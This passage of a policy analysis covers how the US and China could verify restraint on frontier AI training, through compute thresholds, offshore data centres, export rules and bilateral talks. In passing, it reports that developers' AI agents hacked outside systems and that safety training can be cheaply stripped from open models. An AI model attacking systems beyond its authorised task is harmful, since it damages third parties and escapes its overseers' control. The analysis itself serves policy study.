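Regulating computing power would reach these developers better than the state laws do. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^24 operations would take one chip 278,000 hours, or just under 400 chips one month. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $700,000. A startup or university can find the money, but it cannot easily hide 400 chips from the cloud company or computing centre that supplies them.

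A government could require these suppliers to identify large customers and report long training runs, whatever the customer's revenue. There are far fewer suppliers than users to watch, as with the raw material for CFC-11. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and China has about 15%, so the two governments together could cover most of it.

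Suppliers would still miss some runs, because a laboratory might own its chips or split its work among several cloud companies. Reporting would also expose a good deal of legitimate research to officials. Gomes proposes building checks into the chips that could verify what kind of work a chip had done or limit unapproved work. He concedes that older chips would lack these features and that the checks raise civil liberties questions.

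Gomes also warns that restricting open weights could push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. His evidence is mixed. American chip controls have encouraged smuggling, but he also relies on a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden chatbots. The survey shows that employees evade workplace rules, but it is weak evidence that keeping the most dangerous weights private would make anyone less safe.

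Limits on computing power also do little to stop people from modifying a model that is already public. The Stanford researchers adapted theirs for a harmless purpose in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and removing safety training can take even less computing power. No cloud company could distinguish such a job from its customers' ordinary work. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them adapted from earlier ones, and some run on a home computer. A government's last realistic chance to control a dangerous open-weight model is when the original developer decides whether to publish it.

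## Computing and subsidiaries abroad: Chinese firms in Southeast Asia and US developers in the Gulf

American and Chinese developers can train their models abroad. Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia because they cannot buy the best ones in China. American companies are building very large data centres in the Persian Gulf, where energy and investment are plentiful. When firms use offshore compute, meaning AI chips and data centres they own or rent outside their home country, keeping a promise of restraint depends partly on host governments that did not make it.

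### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026). By November 2026 it had approved 117 data centres, of which 55 were operating. Together, the 117 could draw about 23,500 megawatts, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Some serve online shops and social media rather than AI, and American companies are also building data centres in Malaysia.

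The known Chinese projects vary a lot in size. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips owned by an Indonesian telecoms company in Jakarta. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia through a cloud company, Aolani. At half their top speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in a little over two weeks.

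Firms can also carry data by hand instead of sending it over the internet. In another case the Journal reported in 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. They used the data to build a model on about 300 rented servers and planned to take the model home.

Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days after the company was created in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its export blacklist.

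Malaysia's investment agency responded the same day, saying it would advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The trade ministry also corrected the American list, which placed three of the companies in Malaysia. One of them, PT Megaspeed International, was Indonesian and had no data centre in Malaysia. Washington had been investigating that company for two years and still got its country wrong, so it probably knows much less about companies it has not investigated.

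Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. The ministry also said that officials had made routine visits to data centres that Speedmatrix used. The permit rule helps keep chips from leaving for China, and a visit can confirm that they are still in their racks, but officials cannot learn from either what a customer in Hangzhou is doing with the chips.

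### Why renting a chip may not count as exporting it

Export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands. If Nvidia ships a server to a Malaysian company, that is an export to Malaysia. When a Chinese engineer later logs in and trains a model on it, the server stays in Malaysia and the engineer receives only the results. BIS, the US export-control bureau, has treated this remote access as a service outside its rules.

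Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, including foreign subsidiaries. Exporters began to doubt that the requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden rule that had absorbed it. BIS did not confirm that the requirement remained in force until a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) mentions an industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through this gap, but it does not explain the estimate. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had.

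The November 2026 rule addresses renting indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. The limit for such customers is a combined computing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, as Morrison Foerster explain.

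At half their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule should hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model at one site. But the same chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 15 days. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of several sites. The rule was written to slow China's best developers, and an agreement that used the treaty's lower limit would need a much stricter rule.

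Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to withhold the next generation of chips, since Washington cannot easily take back those already exported. The rule also implies that some earlier rentals were illegal, which Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

The rule's origins do not suggest a settled policy. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said that BIS had always written its own rules before. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports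 that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require a licence for the remote use itself, whoever owns the chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. A weaker bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Chip Security Act, now part of the defence bill, could help establish where a chip is, but not who has logged in to it.

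### American developers in the Gulf

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 is building it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The companies planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

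If each Blackwell chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses about 2 kilowatts, 200 megawatts would run roughly 100,000 of them. At half their top speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than a week.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips to the UAE and had licences for another 60,400. In Saudi Arabia, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

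Washington has more say over these sites than over those in Malaysia, because it attached conditions before most of the chips arrived. G42 had to distance itself from China, so it sold its Chinese holdings and promised to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. A 2024 Commerce programme for approved foreign data centres required the host government itself to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

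These terms were meant to keep chips and models away from China. The published terms do not limit what OpenAI or Microsoft may train in the Gulf.

### Who can see a training run, stop it and answer for it

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* notes that one company may own a data centre's site while others guard it, own the computers, protect the network or use the computing power. Each company may come from a different country, so up to three kinds of jurisdiction can apply to the same training run.

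| Basis of a government's power | Alibaba's rented chips in Johor | OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Territory: can inspect the site and cut the power | Malaysia | UAE |
| The firm's nationality: can order it to stop | China for Alibaba, Singapore for Megaspeed | United States for OpenAI and Oracle, UAE for G42 |
| Origin of the chips: can refuse to supply more | United States | United States |

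These governments may not be able to see what the chips are computing. Malaysia can measure how much electricity a building uses, and Megaspeed would know how many chips Alibaba was renting, but perhaps only Alibaba would know what it was training. Beijing could ask Alibaba, while Washington would have to rely on exporters' reports and help from the host state. When Commerce Department agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, they went with the Singapore police.

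Malaysia could stop a run in Johor fastest, by cutting the power. Beijing could order Alibaba to stop, and after what happened to Ant Group and Manus, Alibaba would very probably obey. Washington could do much less at short notice, because a ban on future chips would not shut down those already installed.

Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop operating in Abu Dhabi, and they would probably comply, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The UAE could also cut the site's power, or seize the site and keep the chips running. If it seized the site, Washington could do little except refuse to send more chips.

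Responsibility for a breach is the least clear. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training above some limit, and a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary exceeded it in Johor. Malaysia would not have broken the agreement, because it was not a party to it. China could say that the subsidiary was not Chinese. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company's nationality as depending on where it was incorporated and had its registered office, not on who owned its shares. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead considers a company's headquarters and ultimate parent.

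An agreement would therefore have to make each government responsible for companies its nationals control anywhere in the world. Even then, it might be hard to tell which government was responsible for a breach. Megaspeed, for example, is a Singapore company, but American officials have spent two years trying to establish whom it really serves.

### How the European Union reaches foreign developers

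A government can also have power over a developer that has no chips, headquarters or data centres on its territory, if the developer wants to sell there. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

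Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission intended to use these powers, possibly before the end of the month, to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had hacked outside systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests, because the act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that developers of the most capable models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate what American developers sell in Europe but not the internal work that an agreement on restraint would most need to cover.

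A developer can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Few companies would give up Europe entirely, but one that mainly wanted to use a model for its own research would lose nothing by keeping it from European customers. An order to withdraw a model also could not recall open weights that had already been released.

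The European Commission can compel a foreign developer to let it examine a model, while CAISI in Washington needs the developer's consent. A Chinese official who distrusted American assurances might put some trust in a European investigation of an American company. American officials could use a European investigation of DeepSeek or Alibaba in the same way.

### Could Washington and Beijing do without the host states?

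The US and Chinese governments could probably do a good deal to control the largest training runs without other countries' help. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese and would have to obey orders from home wherever their chips were. The US government also controls the supply of the best chips, and most large-scale AI computing power is in the two countries.

The main gap concerns companies that are neither American nor Chinese. G42 could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days with the 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington has allowed it to buy. Abu Dhabi already has researchers who train their own models. An order from Washington or Beijing would not bind G42, so the two governments would have to get the UAE's agreement or threaten its supply of chips.

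American export rules would also need to change. The November rule limits Chinese customers abroad, while companies with headquarters in the United States need no licence to receive chips in Malaysia and the four other countries the rule singles out, as long as the exporters file reports. China would hardly accept this as a way to verify mutual restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls out of the talks so that the two countries can make progress on technical risks. That makes sense for an exchange of testing methods, but an agreement to limit training would then lack the best tool either government has for controlling computing abroad.

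Computing is easier to find when it is concentrated in large sites. Nobody can hide a 5-gigawatt campus, which needs power contracts, cooling and regular deliveries of new chips. But inspectors still have to find out who is using it and for what. The draft treaty's stricter limit would be even harder to verify, because about 400 H100s could reach it in a month, and they would fit into a corner of almost any of Malaysia's 55 working data centres.

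Malaysia's quick response to the blacklist suggests that host states will cooperate when their industry depends on American chips. But they also have reasons to resist. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and one former project manager told Mustaffa that the November rule might halt as much as half of the capacity already planned in Southeast Asia. Washington's influence would shrink if Huawei could one day supply these countries with good enough chips, and the two governments would then need the host states to join the agreement.

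## How American and Chinese analysts judge each other's control over AI firms

Even if the host states cooperated, Washington and Beijing would each have to judge how far the other's companies obey their government. Those judgements matter as much as the companies' actual obedience, because a government will not accept limits on its own developers if it thinks the other side cannot or will not enforce the same ones. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024, but neither has promised the other anything about its companies.

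### Two and a half years of talks

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, with support from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American chip controls.

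MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. They say the conversation drifted towards politics and trade as a result. The Asia Society is harder on the Americans, because it thinks both delegations lacked people with technical skill and authority over frontier models. This seems fairer, since nobody in the American delegation could have ordered a developer to do anything either.

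In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) calls this a signed agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander explain that it was only a mutual declaration. Each government already wanted the policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Trump took office two months later, and according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round of talks never took place.

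Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a government-to-government dialogue on 19 May, but the White House did not issue a matching statement. Treasury Secretary Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep AI models away from "non-state actors". Trump said he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

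Bessent's aim of keeping the best models from criminals and terrorists would be difficult to achieve without binding companies, because a serious attempt would have to limit which model weights DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish. MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to avoid discussing such limits, because Beijing would see them as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The talks then moved into the trade negotiations. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

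During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

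The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions an action plan for the whole relationship and Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, but no military pledge.

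| Meeting | What Washington announced | What Beijing announced |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks; concern about misuse, including by China | Talks on AI risks; objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal text; Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices | A government-to-government dialogue |
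| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, meeting next by November; an incident channel | An AI dialogue, meeting next in November; an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in major military decisions | Coordination on AI risks; AI to stay under human control |

The two governments use different names for the September dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that both would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), published the same day, still used "artificial intelligence".

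None of these announcements requires a company to do anything, or a government to compel it to. The most specific ones concern nuclear weapons and military operations, which governments control themselves. Like the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, they call for restraint only from each state's own forces.

It is also unclear whether the separate November session took place. Neither government appears to have announced one, and the White House may have meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026)), so obligations on companies were evidently still to be discussed. Trump had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as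 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Who can test a model and who can stop one

The Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to stop a company, and the people with that power mostly cannot test a model.

| Body | What it knows about frontier models | What it can make a company do |
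|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | More about testing them than any other part of the government | Nothing; developers cooperate by agreement |
| Commerce Department (US) | Relies on CAISI for testing | Stop exports and, as with Fable 5, foreign access |
| National Security Agency (US) | A great deal about cyberattacks, less about other dangers | Very little; it decides which models a voluntary scheme covers |
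| Treasury (US) | Little, and its AI staff is small | Little directly, but it leads the talks |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Mostly what models say to the public | Keep a chatbot off the market |
| National Development and Reform Commission (China) | Mostly data centres and industrial planning | Block investments, as with Manus |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (China) | Technical standards; its think tank tests models | Follow industrial standards |
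| China AI Safety and Development Association | A lot, through members that test models | Nothing |

Politics has weakened the American experts further. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's executive order.

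CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025, so American officials would find it awkward to work with. The Asia Society says CAISI and other American agencies have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts.

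Both governments have nevertheless acted quickly against companies, as with Fable 5 and Manus. But neither action required the government to judge a model itself. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Manus had never trained a model. Under an agreement to stop dangerous training runs, officials would have to recognise such a run and convince the other government that they had stopped it.

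The negotiators may have more power than their titles suggest. The Asia Society thinks that China's commerce and foreign ministries cannot direct the security, industrial and planning agencies. But He Lifeng, who oversees the trade talks, still has influence in the planning agency through officials he knows there. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose responsibilities include the internet regulator, also attended the meeting in Shenzhen. On the American side, Bessent's Treasury helped write the November rule on renting chips abroad. By late 2026, each country was represented by people close to real power over companies, though probably not by people who could evaluate an AI model.

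### How Americans see Chinese control

Many Americans see Chinese companies as arms of the Communist Party. In a 2020 speech Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that companies backed by the Party did not answer to independent boards. In the title of an April 2025 report, the House of Representatives' select committee on China called DeepSeek the Party's "latest tool" for spying and stealing. Anthropic, an American developer, took a similar view in September 2025 when it stopped selling its services to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. It argued that the Chinese authorities could legally compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff wanted.

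If Chinese companies are arms of the Party, Beijing could make them follow any restraint it promised. But Americans who believe this usually also believe that Beijing would use the same control to cheat, so they see little value in the promise.

Good evidence supports part of the view that the Chinese state controls its companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no independent court could protect a company that refused. ByteDance and Tencent waited months for chips they had American permission to buy. But the power to demand help does not mean that officials direct everything a company does. Regulators accused Didi of ignoring their instructions, and Alibaba had a party committee for years while it broke competition law.

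Other American specialists think the Chinese state has less control over companies than it seems to. The Asia Society describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design", because Xi has divided responsibility for it among senior leaders. Agencies with overlapping duties check one another, and companies can take advantage of this. When the National Data Administration, created in 2023, tried to inventory companies' data, it reportedly met resistance because the data was valuable to them.

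The illegal CFC-11 factories support this view, since local officials knew about them long before Beijing acted. The Manus case counts against it, since no rival agency obstructed the planning agency's order. Both views are probably right at different times. Chinese agencies seem to pursue conflicting aims until the top leaders take an interest, and then they act together. It would therefore help an American negotiator to estimate how long the leaders would stay interested in a particular promise.

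*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street the week before the Beijing summit, recommends talking to China but signing nothing. As warnings, it cites Japan, which left the naval limits of 1922 after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be even harder to verify, because nobody can count AI capability as inspectors once counted warship tonnage.

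The Soviet case is a serious warning. Moscow ran much of the programme through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, so inspectors would have had to look behind a harmless-looking front. Japan is a weaker example, because it gave the two years' notice the treaty required and the United States was still below its own limits when Japan left. In both cases the government itself chose not to be bound by the limits, so R Street's examples are evidence about a state's intentions but little evidence about whether it can control private firms. R Street's claim that nothing in AI can be counted also goes too far, since chips can be, at least in large data centres.

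According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes agreements that would constrain China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. This plan assumes that Beijing can restrain its developers and would agree to do so while Washington was cutting off their chips. Washington would also need a law to carry out its side of the agreements.

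Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, suggests something between a treaty and talks, in which the two governments would define red lines on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and set up a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious for now. They prefer what Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each country shares its methods and adopts safety measures because it wants them, without asking for anything in return.

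Parallel action avoids the problem of control because neither government has to rely on the other's companies. It would probably work for testing methods or protection against terrorists. It would not help with a measure that each side wants only if the other adopts it too, such as a pause in training. Amodei and Bessent both worry about that case but draw different conclusions.

### How the Chinese see American control

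Chinese officials have some reason to regard American developers as part of the national-security state. The Asia Society warns that close cooperation between the developers and the government can strengthen this impression. Around the time of the Beijing summit, a White House memorandum, a bill in Congress and an Anthropic report all appeared. Fudan University's analysis describes them as parts of the same pressure to tighten chip controls on China, although it does not explicitly call the developers part of the national-security state. A company that lobbies for sanctions on its competitors may only be protecting its business, but to Beijing it probably looks much like a government contractor.

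Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos and included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. It made both decisions before the June order on foreign access. An outsider in China could hardly have told the company's policy from a government ban, since both would have had the same effect. In May, Bessent added to the impression of government control by saying that the government was discussing release dates with Google and OpenAI.

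The Pentagon's contracts and the secret testing of Claude for nuclear risks support the Chinese suspicion that American AI companies are instruments of the state. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use is evidence against it. Although a Chinese analyst could dismiss the quarrel as a dispute over contract terms, since Anthropic had served the armed forces willingly until then, a company that was simply an instrument of the state would not take it to court and win one of two cases.

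Chinese commentators also describe an American government that cannot keep its policy consistent or refuse its own companies. Fudan University notes that Trump said on 15 May that chip controls "didn't come up" in Beijing, and then said that they did. It takes this as a sign that Washington is torn between keeping its technological lead and letting American firms earn money in China. Trump often contradicts himself, so this one exchange is weak evidence. The approval of H200 sales after months of lobbying is much stronger evidence for the same point.

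Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, looked for a way to cooperate without the US federal government. Its *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, as saying that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first. Most leading American developers are based in California, but the US Constitution forbids a state to make an agreement with a foreign power unless Congress consents. California and China could copy each other's rules, but without that consent California could not promise Beijing that it would keep them.

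American policy does change with the president, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Werbach writes that Biden wanted to lead the AI race while dealing with shared risks, whereas Trump believes the United States can win it outright. Yet both presidents kept restrictions on advanced chips for China, though Trump loosened some of them. Analysts at Fudan University see the wish to stop China from catching up as the lasting element in American policy. On this reading, Washington is fairly reliable in restraining Chinese companies but unreliable when it offers to restrain its own. That judgement is harsh, but a Chinese negotiator would find few counterexamples since 2022.

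Fudan University calls chips the most practical test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Americans such as McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of those talks, and Wang reports that Greer did the same in September. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Washington then announced new limits on renting chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and that the two leaders left the dispute unresolved. Chinese officials seem to judge Washington's sincerity on AI safety by its chip policy, though American officials may consider the two subjects separate.

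Wang has a similar worry about the fairness of the incident channel. He asks who would decide that an incident seriously threatened national security, and fears that Washington might set the definition alone. He also points out that Bessent leads for the Americans, while no Chinese agency has clearly taken charge of the channel. Chinese commentators can therefore see that their own government is fragmented, as well as the American one.

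### When a company's breach looks like the state's

People tend to see a foreign government as more centralised than it is, as the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). They know about the quarrels and accidents in their own government, but usually see only the results of another's. Under an AI agreement, this tendency could cause a crisis between states if one government mistook a company's violation for the other government's decision.

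Suppose two American analysts both see a 5% chance that Beijing would secretly approve a banned training run in a given year. They disagree only about how well Beijing controls companies. One thinks its control is almost complete and sees a 1% chance that a company would carry out such a run on its own, while the other sees a 20% chance. American intelligence then discovers a banned run.

For the analyst who believes in near-complete control, the odds that Beijing approved the run are 5 to 1, or 83%. For the other analyst, they are 5 to 20, or 20%. Suppose Beijing then publicly punishes the company. Both analysts think Beijing would do this in 80% of cases if the company had acted alone, and in 40% if Beijing had approved the run and needed someone to blame. The punishment therefore halves each analyst's odds that Beijing approved the run.

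| | Believes in near-complete control | Believes in limited control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Beijing approves a banned run | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a company does it alone | 1% | 20% |
| Belief that Beijing approved, once a run comes to light | 83% | 20% |
| The same belief after Beijing punishes the company | 71% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a sincere response may not help. The two analysts saw the same event and started with the same view of Beijing's honesty, but one would probably advise the president to leave the agreement and the other to ask Beijing for an explanation.

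Something like this already happens without an agreement. The White House memorandum accused actors "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, and Wang reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of it in September. A company has a commercial motive to copy a better model, so distillation is poor evidence of a state plan. Bessent has also spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If the attackers used open-weight models, they could have downloaded them anywhere, and the developer's nationality would be no evidence of who was responsible.

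Officials in Beijing could make the same mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese power company, officials who regarded OpenAI as part of the American national-security state would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American operation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon would have made an accident harder to believe.

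In a November speech reported by Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said that the new channel should let either side alert the other promptly to a serious AI incident. A government that had ordered an attack would be less likely to announce it, so an early warning would suggest that the government sending it had not ordered one. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is far too slow for a crisis. If a company had not yet reported an incident, Beijing could think that Washington was withholding the information.

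Yuyuan Tantian wants the United States and China to agree on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that does not report them. This would let each government judge the other by how it responds, without first settling how much control that government has over its companies. The arrangement would work only if both governments first made their own developers report to them.

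Neither government has much incentive to describe its control accurately. Chinese leaders gain authority at home by appearing to control their companies, but the more convincing they are, the less anyone abroad will believe them when they say a company disobeyed. American officials are tempted to understate their control. Bessent said in May that "Everything has been voluntary by the companies," which would be a convenient excuse if one of them broke an agreement. Four weeks later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so a Chinese official would now have good reason to reject that excuse.
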